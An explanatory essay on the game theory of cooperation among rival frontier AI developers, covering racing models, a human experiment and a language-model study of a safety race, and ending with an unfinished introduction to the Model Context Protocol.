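# How AI developers coordinate without a common authority

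## Cooperation where nobody can enforce it

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People in the field call both these models and the companies that build them the frontier. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compete with Meta and xAI, also American, and with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which are some months behind and let anyone download and run many of their models.

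These rivals depend on one another more than most competitors do. The American companies rely on largely the same makers of advanced chips, and Google sells cloud computing to Anthropic while offering a competing model. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between the companies and read each other's published methods. American and Chinese developers have fewer of these ties because American export controls keep many of the best chips from Chinese developers, though papers and downloadable models move between the two countries fairly easily.

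No institution can make rules for all of these companies and punish the ones that break them, but some of them share more authority than others. Two American developers share courts, contract law and antitrust law, so a judge could hear the case if OpenAI broke a contract with Anthropic. They also share a federal government that could regulate them but has mostly asked them to police themselves, as in the White House Accord of 2026. An American and a Chinese developer share no government, so it is hard to say who would hear the case if DeepSeek broke a promise to OpenAI.

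The main worry is that competition will make AI less safe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that caution takes money and, worse, time. When one company cuts back on testing to move faster, its rivals can expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut back too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. Drug makers also want to be first, but regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive to sell. By contrast, buyers of AI can rarely judge how safe it is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not.

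In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven developers on their plans for extreme risks from future AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, and that five of the seven got an F. Competitive pressure could produce such grades, but so could not knowing how to do the work.

### Two kinds of problem

People can fail to act together even when nobody would gain by cheating. Drivers need to agree on a side of the road, and once they have, nobody gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. AI developers play one when they choose a common format for connecting their models to other software. They may disagree about whose format to use, but once they choose one, nobody has to enforce the choice.

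Two AI developers who promise each other to hold back new models until they have tested them properly can face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by releasing while the other waits (the temptation payoff, T) and worst by waiting while the other releases (the sucker's payoff, S). If both keep the promise, each gets the reward R, which is better than the punishment P each gets if both break it, so T > R > P > S. If they face this choice only once, each does better by releasing whatever the other does, so both release and get P when they could have had R.

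The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, examines how states cooperate without a world government and sets out the payoff orderings for several such games. The Stag Hunt falls between the two games already described. Hunters who surround a stag all eat well if everyone stays put, but a hunter who runs after a rabbit eats lightly and lets the stag escape. Although nobody wants to cheat a faithful partner (R > T), a hunter who doubts the others will still go for the rabbit, so cooperation fails more from fear than from greed.

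Oye also passes on a warning that people who see conflict should first suspect what he calls Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If two governments both want an arms race more than arms control, no mechanism will produce arms control. An AI developer that is sure it will win a race safely may also prefer racing to cooperating.

### Repeated dealing, and how soon a breach comes to light

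Developers interact repeatedly, so future payoffs also affect their choices. The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. According to Oye, δ is below 1 because people care less about later benefits and because the dealings may end before those benefits arrive.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Keeping the agreement pays R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating pays T once and P in every round after that, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

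R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

and multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose two players earn R = 3 each in every round they both cooperate. A player who cheats earns T = 5 in that round and P = 1 in every later round, because the other player stops cooperating. Staying honest is at least as good as cheating if δ, the weight a player gives each round relative to the one before, is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5. A player with δ = 0.6 earns a discounted total of 7.5 by staying honest and 6.5 by cheating.

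The punishment need not last forever. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made the case for tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It can also sustain cooperation if δ is close enough to 1. With the same payoffs and S = 0, the threshold rises to about 0.67, because a player who cheats can now restore cooperation by accepting one bad round.

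Cooperation that depends on repeated dealings fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Oye thinks this objection matters little for states, which seldom know when their dealings will end. It may matter more for AI developers. If one of them could build a system so far ahead that nobody ever caught up, the contest would have a last round, and developers might see it coming. Askell and colleagues call the case for such an endpoint speculative and think a perpetual race to stay ahead is possible. They add that very fast progress, even without a sudden leap, could make the contest more like a game played only once.

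Then there is secrecy. The formula above lets a cheat enjoy T for one round only. Suppose the others need L rounds to discover the breach. The cheat collects T for L rounds and P afterwards, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If cheating goes undiscovered for L = 2 rounds and the payoffs stay the same, δ must be at least about 0.71 to sustain cooperation. A player with δ = 0.6, who would have kept the agreement under prompt discovery, now earns 8.9 by cheating and 7.5 by staying honest. For L = 12 the threshold rises to about 0.94. Long lags are realistic for AI developers, who can train a model inside their own data centres for months before outsiders see any sign of it.

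Oye makes the same point without algebra, arguing that the fear of reprisal fades where states cannot reliably detect defection. He adds that the parties may disagree about what counts as a breach, and that a government that spots one may be unable to respond, because arms makers resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival cancels its own. He proposes writing down the rules, providing for inspection and dividing a large bargain into small steps so that no single step is worth cheating on.

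Cooperation is also harder with more players, because a deal takes longer to find and it is more likely that one of them is reckless. Retaliation also hurts bystanders. If Anthropic responded to a breach by Meta by racing harder, OpenAI and Google would suffer for a breach they had not committed. A smaller group is easier to hold together but is useless for some purposes. Oye's example is an embargo on a critical technology, which a single outside supplier can defeat.

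### Reputation, monitoring and hostages

One answer to the bystander problem is to tell everyone whom to avoid. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model this in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, drawing on the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant places traded promises to deliver or to pay. In the model, no two traders meet twice and nobody knows a partner's past, so without an institution to inform them, everyone cheats.

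The model then adds a judge who keeps records but cannot seize anything. Before a deal, each trader pays a small fee to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. After the deal, a victim may pay to bring a complaint, and the judge awards damages against a proven cheat. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and later partners who ask will not deal honestly with that trader again. Only traders who asked beforehand may complain, which gives each trader a selfish reason to make the checks that everyone else depends on.

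Damages must be large enough to cancel the cheat's gain and make complaining worthwhile for the victim, but paying them must cost the cheat less than the future trade it would lose by refusing. The range that meets these conditions can be wide. In one case that Milgrom and colleagues work out, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, the enquiry takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. Honest trade still holds if δ is 0.9.

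The story is doubtful as history. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), which draws on research by Edwards and Ogilvie, the fairs had no private judges, and a dedicated public court served them. The legal scholar Emily Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, regards the broader account of a private merchants' law as a myth. These objections don't affect the algebra, but they remove the evidence that merchants once made such a system work without a public court behind it.

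In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied villages and irrigation societies that had managed shared pasture, forest or water for generations with no outside authority helping with daily enforcement. She found that reputation and shared norms were not enough, and that in every long-lived case people also put effort into watching each other and punishing breaches.

They made it easy to watch one another. Where farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next in line is waiting and sees at once if the farmer before him overruns his turn. In parts of Spain the guards keep a share of the fines. Watching also benefits the farmer who does it, because seeing his neighbours comply assures him that it is safe to keep complying. In a federation of nine Philippine irrigation societies, members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous work in 1980, and attendance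 was about 94 per cent.

Ostrom's villagers set small penalties for a first breach and raised them with repetition, up to banishment, whereas the players in the derivation above answer one breach by defecting forever. For someone who normally complies, a light fine is enough of a reminder, and a heavy one causes resentment. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village stole wood from the commons, and everyone knew it. Witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy, the thieves limited how much they took, and the commons survived.

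It is doubtful how much of this carries over to AI. Ostrom picked her cases because they had lasted, and she calls her list of design principles speculative. The farmers she studied expected their grandchildren to work the same land, and they did not differ greatly in wealth or skill. AI developers differ enormously in size, new ones keep arriving, and they can't watch each other's work the way farmers can watch a neighbor's water use.

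Oliver Williamson studied hostages as another way to support cooperation. *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes commitments, which partners use to make exchange safe, from threats, which a rival uses to try to gain an advantage. Both usually involve irreversible investments, and a huge new data centre might serve as either. His later book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), extends the argument with a model of a supplier who must build special equipment for a buyer who may later cancel.

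For example, suppose the equipment costs 0.15, with no resale value, and each unit then costs 0.20 to make. The buyer learns only later what the product is worth to it, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If cancelling is free, the supplier has to charge 0.50 to break even, and the buyer cancels whenever the product is worth less than that, even if it is worth more than the 0.20 it would cost to make. Now suppose the buyer posts a bond of 0.15 as a hostage, which it forfeits if it cancels. The bond covers the supplier's equipment cost if the buyer cancels, so the supplier can break even at a price of 0.35. Because cancelling now costs the buyer 0.15, it takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than 0.20, which is efficient because that is the cost of making it. The buyer's expected gain rises from 0.125 to 0.17.

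Giving a hostage is risky because the holder may want to keep it. A supplier could provoke a cancellation, or use the fine print to claim one, and keep the bond. Williamson suggests that where the hostage serves only to show good faith, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because she is less tempting to the captor. But where the supplier needs compensation for a real loss, a hostage that is worthless to the holder cannot provide it. Oye sees a related risk among states, since a state that makes itself easier to trust in this way often makes itself easier to exploit.

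### Five conditions for AI developers

Repetition deters cheating and, as Askell and colleagues note, can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt. If the earlier payoffs apply with S = 0 and δ = 0.8, and each developer either always cheats or cooperates until the other cheats, then two cooperators earn 15 each over the whole game and two cheaters earn 5 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 9, and the cooperator earns 4. A developer no longer gains by cheating a cooperator, but it still has to decide whether its partner will cooperate.

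Askell and colleagues give the rule for that decision. Let p be the probability that the other side cooperates. Call the payoff from mutual cooperation a, from cooperating alone b, from cheating a cooperator c, and from mutual defection d. Cooperating is rational when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the figures just given, p has to exceed one in seven, or about 14 per cent. If a breach takes two rounds to surface, the cheat's total rises to 12.2, the victim's falls to 3.2, and p has to exceed about 39 per cent. Cooperation therefore requires more patience and more trust in the other side when breaches are discovered late.

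The five conditions that Askell and colleagues list are the five terms of the inequality.

| Condition | Meaning | What could help among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | Openness about plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | a is high | Customers who pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | b is not too bad | A market in which the runner-up still does well |
| Low advantage | c is low | Fines and liability for unsafe releases |
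| Shared downside | d is low | A common belief that a careless race would hurt everyone in it |

*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) had already set out nearly the same conditions for states. Askell and colleagues apply them to the AI industry. When the leading developers are close together, a small saving on safety can change who is ahead, so c goes up. Each leader knows this about the others, so p goes down. Disagreement about risk has a similar effect. A developer that thinks the dangers are small sees little harm in cutting corners, and its more cautious rivals expect this and trust it less.

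They acknowledge that the inequality leaves some things out. Real companies choose how much to spend on safety, while companies in the model either cooperate or defect. A company may also defect unintentionally because it fails to foresee the results of too little testing, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. This last problem seems the most serious, because every support described above depends on somebody noticing when a company defects.

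Askell and colleagues count developers as cooperating if each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, even if they compete on everything else. Other industries have tried this. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The nuclear body has the better reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. The US government could provide similar enforcement for American AI developers, but not for American and Chinese developers together.

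## A model and an experiment on racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of the danger of competition between AI developers. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the level of safety the winner kept, and otherwise it causes a disaster. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five if taking risks helps a team about as much as skill does, nobody knows how skilled any team is, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution. *AI & Society* published the model in 2016.

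In that model, a team that slows down cannot then respond to whether its rivals do the same. The economists Drew Fudenberg, at MIT, and Andrew Koh, at Columbia University, built a model in which it can. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they use it to study when two firms that care only about profit would hold AI to a safe pace without a government making them.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

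At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two units of time gains two units of capability. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the progress of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) and public institutions, and the firms cannot affect it.

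Risk depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm's capability is at or below the safety threshold, but once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment. The hazard rate λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time, either stays constant or rises as the firm's capability moves further above the threshold. With a hazard rate of 0.9, the chance of a disaster in one hundredth of a time unit is about 0.9 per cent. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if one of them was careful. After a pause, the risk lasts until the safety threshold catches up, because the model that is too capable still exists.

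Before any disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, two firms that advance in step both see their profits grow, at rate α − β. The firms discount future profit at rate r, which plays the same role as δ in the repeated games above, except that a higher r means less patience, not more.

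Fudenberg and Koh compare racing by both firms with what they call pacing. Two firms that are pacing stay level with each other and with the safety threshold, so both move at speed g and run no risk. If one of them has fallen behind, it races until it has caught up. Take two firms that start level at the threshold, and suppose the hazard above it is constant. Per unit of initial profit, each course is worth

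pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing increases the growth of profits by (1 − g)(α − β) and the risk of losing them by λ, so pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

### When the firms race and when they pace

If the hazard rises with the gap, it has no single value, so Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as under the rising hazard. Their main theorem classifies the outcomes by effective hazard. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies, each depending only on the current state, where neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy.

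| Effective hazard | Equilibria | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

The two cutoffs come from two cases, one where both firms slow down and one where a firm that is slightly ahead slows alone. If both drop from speed 1 to speed g, each gives up profit growth of α(1 − g) but gets β(1 − g) back because its rival has also slowed. If the firm that is slightly ahead slows alone, it gives up α(1 − g) and gets nothing back. Either slowdown avoids the hazard for as long as it lasts. A firm that is level with a racing rival and slows alone also gives up α(1 − g), but it doesn't avoid the hazard, because the rival carries the frontier past the threshold anyway.

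When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace. This is Oye's Deadlock, and better inspection or more trust would not change it. People outside the firms might still badly want a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took wider harm into account.

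Between the cutoffs, the situation is closer to the Stag Hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, two heads of AI companies described themselves as being in roughly this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), which presents an earlier and simpler model, quotes the exchange. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

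Above the upper cutoff, a leading firm gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows, because the danger to its own profits is great enough. Racing by both firms is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 per unit of initial profit and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, so both firms would be about 16 per cent better off pacing. Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If it slows to speed 0.5 while its rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 time units. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has gained a short safe period but lost its lead. Its payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start.

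The loss is small, and the possible gain is larger. If the rival draws level and then starts pacing, the same arithmetic gives the leader about 0.370. Under Askell and colleagues' rule for when to cooperate, the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is more than about 17 per cent. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful result from another 2026 model, in which a firm that credibly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium, by contrast, the rival ignores the slowdown, so slowing alone costs the firm money.

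Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs when the hazard is constant, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g were 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and at a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing would be the only one of the three outcomes left. More patient firms also find pacing easier if the hazard rises with the gap. When the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, however, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

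The timing of an agreement matters a good deal, because firms that have already raced past the threshold would have to stop completely to return to safety, and wait with flat profits while the hazard continued. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, two level firms would rather race on than wait if safety would take more than about 0.12 time units to catch up. They would pass that point after only about 0.12 time units of racing. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that, in general, pacing requires a safety threshold that is not too far behind, because firms would otherwise lose too much growth and face too much risk of disaster while they waited.

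Cooperation between the firms also does not guarantee safety. Fudenberg and Koh find a case in which firms that can respond to each other's past conduct do better by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. This requires r + λ to be less than α, so it cannot happen in the example, but in other cases cooperating firms could agree to more danger than a cautious outsider would accept.

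### When the rival's best model is hidden

So far each firm has seen exactly what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag L between building a model and releasing it. A new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only L time units after a firm develops it.

Two firms try to keep a pacing agreement under these conditions. Each moves at speed g until it sees the other breach the agreement, then races forever. A firm that cheats runs at full speed, which is 1, for L time units before its rival can know. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, and the lead is permanent because the rival cannot go faster than 1 either. In the repeated games above, by contrast, late discovery gave a cheater only a few more good rounds.

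Fudenberg and Koh give a general formula for what cheating pays, and a constant hazard makes it short. With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

per unit of initial profit. With no lag this is 0.345, the value of plain racing. With a very long lag it approaches 0.417, which is more than the 0.400 from pacing. The two are equal when L is about 0.61, so the agreement survives a detection lag of up to about 0.61 time units and collapses beyond that. A firm that cheats at exactly this limit ends up with profits about 36 per cent higher than it would have had in a level race, until disaster strikes.

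The same calculation for other constant hazards shows how much the answer depends on the danger.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

Fudenberg and Koh chose the rates to illustrate the model, so the numbers are not in months, and the length of a time unit depends on what the rates stand for. If a discount rate of 3 per unit stands for 30 per cent a year, one unit is ten years and the limit of 0.61 is about six years, with a hazard of 9 per cent a year. If it stands for 100 per cent a year, the limit is about 22 months and the hazard is 30 per cent a year. The pattern still carries over, in that even a short lag ruins the agreement when the firms themselves see only moderate danger.

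Without an outside inspector, a rival learns what a developer has built when the developer chooses to sell it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside a company, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests AI models, could follow internal progress and report it before release. A rival could then respond to cheating sooner, which would reduce the incentive to cheat. A company could therefore profit from letting inspectors in, as long as its rival did the same. But inspectors can't make an agreement hold when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and firms can pace without them when it is above the upper one.

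In the model, hidden work adds no risk until the firm deploys the resulting capability. If using an AI system inside the company is itself dangerous, a firm that cheats starts to bear the risk earlier, which should make cheating less attractive. But its rival is then exposed to a danger it cannot see.

*Racing to Ruin*, the July 2026 paper that contains the Davos exchange, models detection somewhat differently, with a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Firms can only race or stop, and stopping is permanent. When news travels slowly, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind for a long time while the danger kept growing. When news travels fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so they go somewhat further than they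 would if they could observe each other perfectly.

In the next version of the model, each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever happens. If this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is weak, two rational firms almost never race forever. At levels in between, the firms may stop immediately or race forever, and faster news can at first do harm. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to go first, and the equilibrium in which both stop immediately can disappear. It returns when news becomes faster still. A half-built inspection system might therefore undo a truce that rested on trust, although this is a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed.

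Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. In the two-team case described above, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams know each other's skill, because a team that knows its rival is just behind cuts more corners. The teams choose only once, so they cannot use the knowledge to enforce anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn whether a rival has kept to a slower pace and can respond if it has not. An inspector inside a developer would learn both how far ahead the company is and whether it is keeping its commitments, and it seems safer to publish the second than the first.

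### People in the race

The firms in these models calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simpler race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, but lost many to time limits and a comprehension test, and their main analysis covers 338.

Each participant played a company competing with one other participant for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, for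 an expected length of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end received 100 points, which the two players split if they were tied.

At the end of the race, the winner risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points from the rounds.

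In a single round, Unsafe earns more points than Safe whatever the other player does, and two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Any dilemma therefore has to come from the final risk. Two players who always choose Safe can each expect half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 point, or 50 + 9 = 59. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect (50 + 18) × (1 − maximum risk). Mutual safety is the better outcome only if the maximum risk is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent.

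| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56% |

At 10 per cent, then, the players were in a Deadlock, so choosing Unsafe was not a failure to cooperate. The other two groups did face a dilemma, much like the one in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's theorem. A player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe earns only 5.4. If players had to make one choice and keep it, both choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe would be stable outcomes at any maximum risk between about 52 and 92 per cent. Below that range only Unsafe would be stable, and above it only Safe.

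Players could switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which undermines the Safe outcome. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe ever after finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe, and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that one choice carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback, but the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always playing Safe is never an equilibrium in their game once players can respond to each other. Even the smallest breach is worthwhile because the whole prize goes to whoever is in front, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a small lead brings a small advantage.

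In predictions registered before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but they found practically no difference. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, and it did not. The group with a 10 per cent risk did play Unsafe more often, but they added that group later and recruited it months after the others. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Nationality did not predict Unsafe play in their regressions, but the comparison is still weaker than one between groups recruited at the same time.

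They then analyzed 2,888 choices from the second round onward to see what did predict Unsafe play. The rival's last move stood out, with the odds of an Unsafe choice about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later. The response to the rival's move looks like the tit-for-tat of Axelrod's tournaments, and in this game it means a careless player can lead a careful one to play Unsafe too.

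The strength of this result depends partly on the statistical method. In another regression, which allowed each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, the rival's last move had less than half the effect and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). The result about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was significant (p = 0.048) only when the regression also accounted for the first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

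The evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that do well, predicted a much sharper response to risk than the experiment found. When players strongly favour copying successful strategies, the model predicts that nearly all play is Unsafe at risks of 10 and 60 per cent and almost none is at 90. The participants' behaviour changed little across these risks, and the model came close to matching it only when success had a weak influence on copying and players often acted at random. If companies behaved even partly like these participants, the exact cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's theorem would blur, and making the technology more dangerous would not reliably make companies more careful.

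The experiment is a poor guide to catastrophe in one respect, because the setback struck only the winner and a player could be safe by losing. At the highest risk, the best strategy in the evolutionary model is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against an Unsafe opponent, this keeps the player permanently half a step behind and out of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, losing offers no such protection, because a disaster finishes both firms.

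### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a group that included Fernández Domingos and Han gave the same game to seven language models. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy et al., 2026), compares the models' first five rounds with those of the human players, who chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
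| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but seems to have reached it differently. Pham and colleagues asked which facts about the game best predicted each player's next choice. For people, the rival's previous move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight and the gap between the players 14 per cent, which again suggests that falling behind matters less than what the rival does. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rival's previous move carried 7 per cent. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of one model did. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games followed a few cautious patterns, while people showed every pattern in the analysis.

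Some models responded to danger more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and about half the time when it was 90 per cent. Instructions had the largest effect on the models' choices. Pham and colleagues told the model that the company's executive had one of six levels of appetite for risk. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had not predicted choices.

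It is unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. When they presented the same game with a different story, the share of Unsafe choices changed by up to 34 percentage points. The seven models may have kept better track of the race, though four of them were small, cheap versions and nobody ran the same check on them. The results are therefore weak evidence about how AI developers would behave, and somewhat better evidence that a language model's choices in a race depend heavily on how the race is described.

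### What two identical players leave out

The largest omission in Fudenberg and Koh's main model is probably that the firms do no safety work. The threshold rises at speed g whatever they do, while real developers carry out much of the research that the threshold represents. A company that moved its safety researchers to other work would lower g for everyone and keep the benefit for itself. A slowdown might also raise g by freeing people and computers for safety work, or lower it by depriving safety researchers of the stronger models they want to study and use, and the model can't be used to determine which.

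In the model, both firms also know the hazard, and each knows that the other knows it. If one developer instead put the constant hazard at 0.9 and another put it at 0.4, with the other numbers as in the example, the second would prefer racing even if it could trust its rival completely, because its estimate is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. Evidence that raised this estimate would do more to bring about an agreement than inspections would.

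Both firms in the model also have the same top speed, 1, so a firm that is behind never overtakes a leader that keeps racing. A developer with far more chips than its rival would have a higher top speed, so it could accept a pause, rebuild its lead later and lose little, and its rival would know this. In the model, profits also grow smoothly with capability, and no level of capability ends the contest in one firm's favour. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the winner takes everything. If they are right, the last-round problem from repeated games returns.

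The main model also has only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms stop in time when they see each other perfectly extends to larger groups, but only if every firm sees every stop. Pham and colleagues tried races of three to five language models and found no steady trend as the number grew, though the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three motives for racing that Fudenberg and Koh's model combines in one firm: impatience, the fact that some of the danger falls on others, and the contest for position. Of the remedies already mentioned, liability addresses the danger to others, and a market that still rewards the runner-up addresses the contest. It is harder to see what would reduce a company's impatience.

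The people in the experiment played once, for a few pounds, against a stranger they could not talk to. The heads of AI companies know each other, can speak in public and in private, and expect to meet again. They could also sign contracts with each other or set a technical standard long before they tried to agree on a speed.

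## The Model Context Protocol, a standard adopted by rivals

A shared technical standard is about the easiest thing for rival AI developers to agree on. The most widely used example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a calendar, a code repository or a company database. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and competitors in the United States and China now build on it. Anthropic explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source needed its own custom connection, which made connected systems hard to scale.

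### How a model uses a tool

The protocol connects a server and a client. The server sits in front of a tool or data source and describes, in a fixed format, what the tool can do. The client sits inside the AI application and carries messages between the model and the server, so the model never contacts the server directly.

*Tools* (2026), part of the official Model Context Protocol specification, uses a weather service as its example. A user might ask an assistant about the weather in New York.

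1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` message.
2. The server returns a list of its tools. The entry for this one has a name, `get_weather`, a short description in English, and the input it needs, a piece of text giving the location.
3. The client passes the list to the model. From the description, the model judges that the tool fits the question, and it selects it with "New York" as the location.
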